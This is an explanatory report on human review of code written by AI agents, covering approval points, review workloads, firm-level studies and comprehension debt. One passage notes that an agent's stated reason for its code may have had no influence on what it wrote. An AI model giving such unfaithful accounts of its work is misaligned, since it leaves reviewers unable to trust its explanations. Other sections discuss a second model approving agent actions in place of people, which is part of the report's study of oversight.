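# Can human reviewers keep pace with AI reasoning and coding tools, and how can their output be checked?

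## What does checking an AI system's work involve?

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a code editor or a browser. Programmers now give agents whole pieces of work, and some mathematicians and scientists do the same with proofs and experiments. Someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough to use. Software has an established process for this called code review, in which a person other than the author reads a proposed change and approves it, comments on it or asks for revisions. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, date the formal version to 1976, when Michael Fagan set out a procedure for groups to review code line by line in long meetings. Many companies have since adopted a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues read the change on screen when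 they have time. Most of the measured evidence on how people check AI work comes from software, with far less from mathematics or research.

### From a request to a merged change

Suppose a company's invoicing program crashes whenever a customer has no postal address. An employee describes the fault in two sentences and assigns it to an agent. If the company uses Copilot cloud agent, a product of the code-hosting site GitHub, the agent works in its own temporary computing environment. There, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can explore the company's code, edit it and run the automated tests. It edits a branch, a parallel copy of the code, so customers keep using the old version. A session can last at most 59 minutes.

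The agent spends that time in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When asked to fix failing tests, for example, the agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, it repeats the loop, sometimes through dozens of actions. For the invoices, it would probably reproduce the crash, find the line that assumes every customer has an address, and add a rule for customers who have none. It then submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone merges into the main body of code once a reviewer approves it. The reviewer sees the lines that the agent removed and added, with a description.

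A person can check this work at three points: the plan, each single action, and the finished pull request.

Checking the plan takes the least effort. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal but normally doesn't edit the source code until the user approves. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in March that Copilot users can also ask for a plan and review it before the agent writes any code. A plan for the invoice fault might be five lines long. If it includes a bad idea, such as forcing every customer to supply an address, the user can remove it before the agent acts on it. Reviewing the plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes later, when it carries the plan out.

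During the work, the check is a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve one action before it runs. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Some actions need a check at this stage because nobody can undo them afterwards. Claude Code saves copies of files so that users can reverse edits, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for databases or deployments. If the agent deletes a customer table, reviewing the pull request later will not bring it back. In current versions, a second model does this check by default, in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions one reason, which is that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. The low figure alone does not prove inattention, because most single actions are harmless.

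That leaves the pull request, where traditional review happens, but where it is unclear who counts as the author. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that in a repository with required approvals, the approval of the person who receives the agent's pull request does not count, and another reviewer must approve it. GitHub in effect treats that person as a co-author. Researchers have not settled on the same answer. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests get either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

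### What review is for

Programmers most often say that they review code to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked this as their main reason. But when they sorted 570 comments from actual reviews, only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors. The largest group, at 29%, proposed improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused parts, followed by questions and answers about the purpose of the change.

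The early employee who introduced code review at Google wanted above all to force developers to write code that others could understand, rather than to find faults (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018, *Modern Code Review*). When the researchers asked 44 developers there about a recent change, only 2 reported that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 called review at Google valuable. What people expect from a review depends on who the reviewer is. Reid, in *Modern code review*, summarises the Google findings as education and accident prevention among teammates, and gatekeeping when the reviewer belongs to another team. Reviewers also argue about design, though Google's developers disagreed about whether a review was the right place for it.

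A company also needs a person who can explain a change and answer for it when it breaks something at night. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, lists this accountability among the parts of the job that do not transfer to a model. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, reasons that if machines cannot be accountable, people have to be able to understand what machines produce.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, disagrees with nearly all of this. He argues that agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost, including knowledge transfer, because an agent can explain any change on demand. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture, and regulated code where a named person must bear legal accountability. The paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence measures how well agents fix bugs, which is a different skill from spotting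 them in a finished change. The argument about knowledge transfer looks weakest, because an explanation teaches nothing if nobody reads it, and nobody would have to. Monperrus also concedes that teams may lose the informal conversations in which they share knowledge. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists a loss of shared knowledge among the risks of its own proposal for AI-assisted review, citing a finding that about 27% of open-source pull requests contain some teaching. However, its prediction that teams will grow less capable is also untested.

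### When checking is easier than producing

Suppose the agent has written a routine that sorts invoices by date. A reviewer can read the code and work out what it does. She can also test it on twenty lists of invoices. If it passes, she knows it works on those lists, and it is more likely, though not certain, to work on others. She can ask for a formal proof that it sorts every possible list correctly, written in a language such as Lean so that a small program can check each step. Or she can rely on the opinion of a model judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output.

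Tests and proofs both depend on a correct statement of what the routine should do. If a proof shows only that the output is in date order, a routine that discards all the invoices and returns an empty list still satisfies it. A human reader or a model judge might notice the gap, but neither is guaranteed to.

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku takes a good deal of trial and error, but checking a completed one only means confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits one to nine. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 attempts, while checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Both problems have a complete rule for what counts as right, and the rule is quick to apply.

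A design choice has no such rule. The invoicing program could store the address in each invoice or look it up in the customer file every time, and both versions pass today's tests. Which is better depends on what the company will want in two years, so a reviewer has to think through much the same considerations as the designer did. A missing requirement is even harder to catch. If one country's tax rules require an address on every invoice, the agent's fix replaces a visible crash with a stream of invalid invoices. No line of the code is wrong, so the reviewer has to know the rule or think to ask about it. Osmani expects that humans will have to find missing requirements for some time, because a model reviews the code that exists, although a hurried human may well miss them too.

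Ordinary bugs fall in between. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents said that finding defects required more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer. One explained that a small change can require reading much more code than the change itself. When reviewers at Microsoft got stuck, they often went to talk to the author. Osmani points out that the reasoning behind an agent's pull request has usually been thrown away and that no human author ever worked it out, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the intent alone. Checks on research also vary in how much understanding they require. Anyone can recompute an average, but judging whether an experiment measured the right thing takes most of the knowledge needed to design it.

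### How fast a person can read

For a long time the cost of reading did not matter much, because writing cost more. Osmani calls this a happy accident: senior engineers got through code more quickly than juniors could turn it out, and review kept up although nobody had planned it that way. Google's logs from 2014 to 2016 show how light the load could be. Sadowski and colleagues found that the median change altered 24 lines and that the median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four. Reviewing took an average of 3.2 hours a week, and the median change cleared the whole process in under four hours. (Monperrus puts the cost of review at 10 to 15% of working hours and cites the Google paper for it, but 3.2 hours is 8% of a forty-hour week.)

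A 2006 study at Cisco is a much larger source than most on how fast people can read code carefully. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product. The people who ran the study summarized 2,500 of these reviews in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. They advised reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. They concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code at all.

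These are rules of thumb from an interested party, since Smart Bear, the company behind the study, sold the review software Cisco was using. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, notes that the defect counts came from a sample of 300 reviews, that 61% of these found nothing, and that the study had no control group. The measure is also unreliable, because the researchers counted defects found per thousand lines without knowing how many there were to find. A quick look at clean code therefore scores the same as a careless look at bad code. Still, reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per thousand lines than average 87% of the time, and reviewing faster probably does mean missing more. The exact thresholds come from human-written code of 2006.

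At Cisco, authors had annotated their code before about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while annotating. Conley suspected that the explanations had made the reviewers less vigilant. It would be useful to know who was right, because an AI agent's pull request also comes with an explanation.

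At a limit of 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need two and a half hours, spread over three sittings, to read a thousand-line change. Osmani reckons that an agent writes that much in less time than he needs to read a paragraph. A developer who reviews for 3.2 hours a week could review 1,280 lines, or roughly one such change.

### Why a small rise in supply can swamp a team

Reading speed gives a team a capacity, and delays grow in an unintuitive way as the work approaches it. For the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, the mean time that a change spends waiting and under review is

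mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates in changes per day. A team that can review 10 changes a day and receives 8 takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a day, per change. Now let arrivals rise by 23%, to 9.84 a day. The team can still handle all of them, yet the mean time becomes 1/0.16, or 6.25 days. The number of changes in the queue or under review, which equals arrivals multiplied by mean time, goes from 4 to about 62.

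The reason is that a team needs spare capacity to clear its backlog. Changes arrive unevenly and some take far longer to review than others, so every team has bad days that leave a backlog. With 8 arrivals a day, the team can clear two changes from the backlog daily. With 9.84, it clears one about every six days, and the next bad day comes long before it has finished. Above 10 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows for as long as the overload lasts. Ronacher calls this "an accumulating failure" and sees only two remedies, slowing the inflow or turning work away.

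The model assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary widely (many short, a few very long), and that the team acts as a single reviewer taking changes in order. Real teams differ on all three points. If every review took the same time, the mean would rise from 0.3 to 3.2 days, which is still a more than tenfold increase. The 6.25 days is a long-run average, and a queue this close to its limit would take a year or more to reach it. The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers keep reading at the same pace however long the queue gets. Under pressure, people can skim changes or approve them unread, which keeps the queue short but makes the checking worse.

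## How far has review fallen behind the supply of AI-written code?

When a firm adopts coding agents, its pull requests take about 50% longer to clear review, and the amount of finished work rises much less than the amount of code. The best evidence for this is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a working paper that two Harvard economists revised repeatedly that year. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records combine coding activity on GitHub with tasks from Jira, where teams list their work and mark it as done, and also include calendars, staff data and the use of three AI tools.

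The results changed a good deal between versions, so it matters which version a figure comes from. The 4 August version covers 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The 14 November version, which Woodruff (2026) describes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, runs to August 2026 and covers 655 firms and 720,542 developers. *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same sample.

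### Comparing early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design to separate the effect of agents from other changes over the same period, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't do. Suppose two firms each submit 100 pull requests a month. One adopts agents in March and is submitting 140 a month by August. The other has no agents yet and has grown to 115. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference, 25 pull requests a month. The design is staggered because firms adopt agents at different dates, so the second firm can serve as a comparison until it adopts them too.

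This works only if the two firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because buying such a tool involves security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and the time these take probably has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The assumption would fail if, for example, firms rushed approval because they had a big launch coming, since their pull requests would have risen anyway.

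Other errors make the effect look too small. Chen and Stratton count every employee as treated once a firm adopts the tool, even those who never open it. Some developers at the comparison firms have probably used agents on their own accounts.

### More code, and a smaller rise in finished work

The August version separates agents from the older coding assistants, which suggest code as a developer types or answer questions in a chat window. Assistants raised lines of code by 12% and pull requests by 5%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Agents produced statistically significant increases of 30% in lines of code and 23% in pull requests.

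To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved Jira issues (tasks whose code has gone into use) and resolved epics (whole features or projects). Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but not significantly. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% from agents, but a smaller one, such as 8%, would fit the data. The counts could understate the rise in output if issues had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

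The November estimates are higher. Finished issues rose by 13.7%, an increase that Chen and Stratton call borderline and that is above the upper limit in their August version. Newer agents may have helped finish more work in the five added months, but the set of firms also changed, so we can't tell from the two versions whether the agents caused the difference.

The table compares the versions. The August review figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, and the November figures come from Woodruff.

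| After a firm adopts agents | August version, 718 firms | November version, 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant change, at most +12% | +13.7%, borderline |
| Time in review | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

The 56.1% covers the whole time from submission to approval. Within that, changes wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself then takes 58.5% longer. (A total can't grow less than both of its parts, so these are presumably separate estimates with slightly different samples or definitions.)

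These delays are serious, but far smaller than the simple waiting-line formula predicts for a team near its limit. By the same formula, a 23% rise in pull requests would delay reviews by 49% in a team that had been using about 59% of its review capacity. So most firms either had some slack or found more time for review, and there is good evidence that they found more time. In the November version, coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. The August version found no significant change in employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total headcount. Firms seem to have moved existing engineers from writing code to checking it.

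### More changes, and more work on each

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, agents can slow review because they increase the number of changes and can lower the quality of each one, which gives reviewers more to correct.

According to Pipeline Mag, the August version found that reviewers requested revisions on 13% of pull requests before firms adopted agents and on about 25% afterwards. More volume would by itself lengthen the wait for review, but it would not obviously increase the share of pull requests sent back. Longer changes can't explain the increase either, because the average pull request did not get significantly bigger.

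The two causes compound each other. For example, a firm that used to receive 100 pull requests a month and send back 13 would now receive 123 and send back about 31. If each returned request needs one more review, the number of reviews rises 36%, from 113 to 154, but the number of requests that pass the first time rises only 6%, from 87 to 92. That 6% is close to the small rise in finished work, although the match may be a coincidence, since many of the returned requests are presumably merged later.

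Extra reviewers shorten a queue whatever its cause, and a firm can also ask developers to check and repair an agent's draft before they submit it. Pipeline Mag therefore goes too far when it concludes that firms adding reviewers are treating the wrong cause because the problem is the quality of the drafts. It quotes Chen and Stratton as writing that relief from a quality problem "would require improvements in the technology itself". Better drafts would still help more than either measure, because they would remove the need for a second reading.

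The extra revisions may also have causes other than worse drafts. Chen and Stratton interviewed 21 engineers, including a junior who described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The company then required a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code. Only one person on the junior's project could do so, and they looked at the junior's work about once a week. Some of the measured delay therefore comes from stricter rules, and some of the extra revisions may come from reviewers now holding AI code to a higher standard. The data can't separate these effects from a real decline in quality.

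### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed individual developers instead of firms and found the same pattern, with a much steeper drop. They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool, for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

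Interactive agents, which work alongside a developer in real time, raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases of new versions by 20%. The researchers estimated that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, that the researchers did not estimate how autonomous agents affected releases, because they can't release software directly. The 30% therefore combines a 10% gain from autocomplete with the 20% from interactive agents (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32, or about 30%).

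Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a production function in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other, at 0.25. Zero would mean not at all. For a single stage of production in which code and human effort count equally, the function is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

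where both inputs start at 1 and the exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies the code by ten, output rises by 26%, and no further amount of code adds more than a fraction of a percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model stacks several such stages on top of one another.

Much of this loss can't be due to reviewers, because the steepest drop, from 741% more lines to 65% more pull requests, comes before they see the code. Either pull requests became about five times as long, or much of the code never went to review. Many GitHub repositories are personal projects, so unreviewed code probably explains a large part of the drop. In the Jellyfish firms, lines and pull requests rose by similar amounts.

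Review is not the only slow step after coding. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a post named after the paper, the blogger muratbuffalo (2026) objects that economists are imposing a tidy "production hierarchy" on messy work, and restates the paper's result using Amdahl's law. This rule from computing holds that speeding up one part of a job can save only the time that part used to take. Dubach cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code makes up 25 to 35% of software development. At 30%, doubling the speed of that part would raise output by 18%, and making it instantaneous would raise output by 43%. The remaining time goes to understanding requirements, debugging, meetings, documentation and review. O'Reilly adds compliance, infrastructure and release processes to the list, but also reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic,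 named verification, code review and security as her team's new bottlenecks.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may be slow to find them. The researchers could judge quality only from measures such as ratings and downloads, and they had no data on internal company software. They warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields, where AI use is less advanced. There is no comparable measurement for mathematics or research.

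### Is slow review a failure?

Woodruff argued in a November essay that a team with three times as much code to check must either spend all its time on review or approve changes without really reading them, and that most teams do the latter. He withdrew the claim within days, after reading the new version of Chen and Stratton. Approvals had come more slowly and with more comments, and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly, whereas careless review should have led to faster approvals, fewer comments and more bugs. Woodruff now argues that review is slow because reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back, and that this explains why pull requests rose 35.7% but finished issues rose only 13.7%.

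He is probably right that rubber-stamping is not the normal response in these firms, but the rest of his argument is weaker. A change that a reviewer sends back can be merged a week later, so catching faults mostly delays work rather than preventing it. Some of the extra pull requests may be cleanup that closes no issue, and steps other than review can also delay work. To show that reviewers catch more faults, a researcher would need to know how many the changes contained, including those the reviewers missed.

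The 35% rise in comments per pull request is also ambiguous, because much of the apparent extra care may have come from AI review tools. Pipeline Mag reports that in the August version, these tools wrote 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes their comments, and they wrote few before, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%.

The labour figures support the same conclusion. In the November version, review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so reviewers put in about as much effort per line as before. Woodruff describes the typical firm as "reading harder", perhaps because each review takes 58.5% longer. But that figure probably measures elapsed time, including time the reviewer spends in meetings or waiting for the author to reply. If the drafts are worse, the same effort per line may not be enough.

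The bug reports are the best evidence that quality has held up. Jellyfish, summarising a preliminary version of the paper that covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also said that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Finished software can stay as good while drafts get worse, if reviewers catch the extra problems. But a bug is counted only when someone notices and reports it, which may be months after the code goes in. Woodruff himself points out that the paper has no data on production incidents, meaning failures in software that customers are using, so a firm's outages could have doubled without any change in its number of bug reports.

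*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, and Awan concludes that a broader trend explains the change. After agents arrived, developers also wrote pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer and tested somewhat more.

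This rules out agents as the cause only if the comparison group did not use AI, and it may have. Contributors to a repository with no visible agent can still use one privately, a problem that Demirer and colleagues avoided by going back a year. If some did, AI could be part of the broader trend. Whatever the cause, Awan's result shows that the slower, more heavily commented reviews at the Jellyfish firms are not universal.

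The most alarming numbers come from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics and so gains customers when managers worry about AI's effect on their teams. *Software Development Bottlenecks*, a post on the blog of the software company Anadea, summarises Faros's records of 22,000 developers. At the peak of AI adoption, the chance that a merged pull request would lead to a production incident had more than tripled (up 242.7%). The time to first review was up 156.6%, and the share of pull requests that nobody reviewed was up 31.3%. The post mentions no comparison group, so other changes over the same two years may account for some of this. Jellyfish sells a similar product, but outside economists did the analysis there, and the company checked their manuscript only for confidential information. The Faros figures are therefore weaker evidence, but they do measure incidents, and they are a reason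 not to treat steady bug reports as proof that there is no problem.

The difference may also lie in the firms. Woodruff suspects that companies which pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most. If so, Faros's customers should be disciplined too, which makes its figures harder to dismiss. According to Scientific American, DORA, a research team at Google, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for a 2025 report. Anadea summarizes the report's finding as AI amplifying the system it enters, so that healthy teams speed up and unhealthy ones break faster. If that is right, the Jellyfish average would make badly run firms look better than they are. The average is also a poor guide to people who work alone, since, as Osmani points out, a solo developer with no users has a different problem from a team that maintains a ten-year-old application.

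### The pressure to speed it up

In the November version, Chen and Stratton use their model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps its present pace while coding continues to speed up, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year on average, and then levels off because review capacity limits how many changes can get through. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year.

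These are projections from a model, and the estimates behind them average over agents, some more than a year old. Better agents could produce better drafts, which would reduce the review burden even if reviewers read no faster. But the size of the gap shows how much firms stand to gain from faster review, and Woodruff worries about how they will achieve it. A firm can ask for smaller changes, write better tests and give reviewers tools that help them understand a change sooner. Or it can approve more changes automatically, let one model sign off on another's work and set a target for the time to merge. Both approaches shorten approval times, so a manager who watches only those times can't tell which one the firm has taken until failures appear in production, perhaps months later.

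Adopting AI review tools has not been enough so far. In the November version, 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI tools for code review, yet people still did most of the reviewing. Hiring is also slow to help, because new reviewers would first have to learn the code, which the reviewer already knew in 82.8% of reviews. Developers have traditionally done much of that learning by writing code, and at these firms they now spend 22.7% less labour on writing it.

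## Do reviewers understand the code they approve?

Most reviewers say they only partly understand AI-written changes. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, November 2026) reports the results of a survey by LeadDev, a publisher and conference organizer for engineering managers. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Yet 82% said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. Many reviewers therefore read the code but approve changes they could not fully explain.

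CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers struggle. The answers also measure confidence rather than understanding. Even before AI, reviewers may never have followed every detail of their colleagues' work, and there are no earlier figures for comparison. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and modesty is a less likely explanation for that answer.

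### Why neat code can be hard to understand

Suppose the agent's fix to the invoicing program looks up the customer's address and, if nothing comes back, waits a fifth of a second and tries again, up to three times. The code is tidy and the tests pass, but the reviewer wants to know why it tries three times. A human author might answer that the address service is slow in the mornings, or admit to having copied the loop from another file. The employee who submitted the agent's change can't answer, because he wrote only two sentences about a crash. The agent can give a reason if asked, but that reason may have had no influence on the code it wrote.

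So the reviewer has to find out for herself, perhaps by reading the address service's code and logs. If she deletes the loop and the service really is slow, some invoices will go out without an address. If she keeps it without knowing why, the next person to read the file will have the same question.

Neat code also gives reviewers fewer clues about where to look for mistakes. A human author who was unsure often leaves traces, such as a clumsy name or a missing test, and an experienced reviewer looks harder at those places. A language model can write a mistaken line as neatly as a correct one. Agarwal and colleagues quote a practitioner who says, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones".

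Large changes are also harder to understand because more files can affect each other. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) quote a Microsoft developer who says that people can now generate a pull request covering 90 files. That many files form 4,005 pairs that could affect each other, compared with 3 pairs for three files. Most of the pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to know which ones are related. It is unclear how common such large changes are. In the LeadDev survey, 67% said that pull requests had grown, but Chen and Stratton's company records showed no significant increase in average size.

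In traditional review, the author at least understood the change, and a careful reviewer became the second person who did. When an agent writes the change, the person who submits it may not have read it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey with 116 respondents, only a quarter said they read AI-written code carefully, line by line, before running it. Some of the others presumably read it before submitting it, but a reviewer can't tell who did.

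### What practitioners think happens next

Agarwal and colleagues tried to work out how these difficulties affect one another. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, removed those that were not really about code review, and drew a random sample of 3,100 recent ones. Language models labelled passages in the sample, and the researchers then built a causal theory from the labels, largely by hand. The theory has 26 constructs (things that can rise or fall, such as reviewer skill or the depth of a review) and 67 relationships. Nearly all the relationships are claims that a rise in one construct raises or lowers another.

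When the intent behind code is lost, which the researchers call opacity, the reviewer works more slowly because she has to reconstruct the code's purpose. She also catches less, even when she tries hard, because she has nothing to compare the code with. For example, she can't say that three tries is wrong for an address lookup if nobody knows how many it should make. The work is also draining, so she becomes less willing to do it well. Polish is a separate problem, because it makes reviewers read less closely. A reviewer who distrusts AI code reads more closely and catches more, but takes longer.

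Weak reviews lead to comprehension debt, the growing gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. People learn a codebase partly by reading changes carefully, so a team that skims them learns less about its own program. When a later change touches code that nobody understood, the review is likely to be shallow again. According to the theory, even thorough reviewers build up comprehension debt if they concentrate on the overall design and leave the individual lines to automated tools.

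Whether a loop like this spirals out of control depends on how strong it is. Suppose a team's score on a test of its own code drops by 10 points, and the shallower reviews that follow lower it by another 5, then 2.5, and so on. The total loss would level off at 20 points. If each drop instead led to a larger one, such as 10 points followed by 11, the losses would keep growing. The theory gives the direction of each relationship but not its size, so we can't tell from it which case is closer to the truth.

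It also describes what practitioners believe, not what has been measured. Agarwal and colleagues call it a proposed theory that others should test. They warn that outspoken early adopters and vendors write a disproportionate share of such posts, and that language models may have written some of them. Their GitHub data also don't show a steady decline in human review, since the share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026.

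### When the debt comes due

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman, a software developer and trainer. A team borrows time by accepting code it does not understand, and has to make up that time when someone needs to repair or extend the code.

Ahmad analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at a Swedish university, who built an app in teams over eight weeks and could use AI as they liked. One student wrote that even the simplest syntax was hard to understand when they wanted to change the code. Ahmad distinguishes this comprehension debt from technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code itself, which software tools can often detect. Comprehension debt is a gap in people's understanding, so it can grow even when the code is clean and every test passes.

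*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of teams that develop software agents, describes professional developers under pressure to deliver who knowingly accepted working code before they understood it. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code."

Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners about how their teams supervise AI-written code. Several described "false correctness", where code looks right at first glance but is hard to judge in its context. One described it as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another could no longer change parts of a system because he could not trace why they were where they were. On one of his projects, AI-generated changes had piled up for several months without enough people to review them. When the design problems became visible, the team had to discard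 a substantial feature and rewrite it from scratch. He thought that without AI the team would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems sooner.

A third interviewee, a software architect, estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it, so 20 minutes of agent work would need at least an hour of review. The ratio compares two steps of the same AI-assisted job, so it doesn't mean that review has become slower than it was before AI. It would rise if agents got faster and reviewers did not change. The figure is also one person's estimate, from a study with only five interviewees, one of whom co-authored the paper.

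Companies have always run code that nobody on staff understands, because the people who wrote it have left, so it is reasonable to object that this problem is not new. Stolze and Strässle also cite an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers, some of whom extended code that others had written with or without AI. The researchers found no significant difference in how easy the code was to maintain. If that holds more widely, AI-assisted code is no harder for a newcomer to learn than other code. But a team can now have a great deal of new code that none of its members know.

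How much this matters depends on what the code does. The architect said nobody may need to understand a short-lived prototype line by line, but someone has to understand every statement of a database migration. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly argues that a team can use AI heavily and have little comprehension debt, while a single critical component that nobody can explain creates a lot. The amount of AI-written code is therefore a poor measure of the problem, since a company could probably accept a hundred help pages whose layout code nobody had studied, but not one tax calculation that nobody could explain.

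### Testing people on their own code

The evidence above comes from what people say about their own understanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested understanding directly with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of Java by hand and produced another with the help of a chat model. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in code for all three tasks, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a limit by one, and asked the participants to find them. Nobody had told the participants about this test beforehand, so they had no reason to study the code more than usual.

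On average, the 35 participants found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves than in the code they had generated, and they finished 20% faster. The gap is fairly small, and uncertain with so few people. But participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. This result probably matters more for code review, because handing a whole task to an agent is closer to how those participants worked.

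The experiment used single methods (short, self-contained routines) and a modest model, and tested participants the same day. A real pull request from an agent can be many times longer, and the person who submitted it may have to explain it months later. Other small experiments had mixed results. In one by Balepur and colleagues, described by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built websites, and those who used an agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In another, with 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI.

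These studies test the person who produces the code, not the reviewer. They still matter for review because a reviewer who doesn't understand the code has traditionally asked the author to explain it.

### Work beyond one's own ability

Some developers now submit code that they could not have written without AI. In August 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before, and analysed 331 answers. In 24.2% of them, developers described work beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity. Some meant that they could run several projects at once, but others described back-end engineers building user interfaces, or setting up deployment pipelines without having had the skills to do so.

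One developer used to depend entirely on colleagues with database and data science skills for analysis and reporting, but no longer does. Those colleagues understood the work because they did it. Now they might see the developer's work only if someone asks them to review it.

Choudhuri and colleagues worry about what they call the hollow orchestrator, a developer who no longer understands the changes they approve. They say this could happen if an agent writes more of the code each month and the developer approves more and writes less, while the developer's judgement stays the same or declines. One survey respondent feared this and expected to miss more mistakes as their knowledge of the field "gets stale". A few comments support the argument, but the survey can't show how common the problem is. Only 8.9% of invited developers responded, and the question asked what they had gained, so they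 had little reason to mention what they had lost.

The same answers contain evidence for the opposite view. In 35.3% of them, developers said AI helped them understand or learn things faster. One developer said they could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. If that understanding is real, AI could make people better at reviewing code outside their specialty. But this evidence is also self-reported, and a developer who can start work on a codebase may still be unable to spot what is wrong with a change to it.

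### Does writing less code make people worse at reviewing it?

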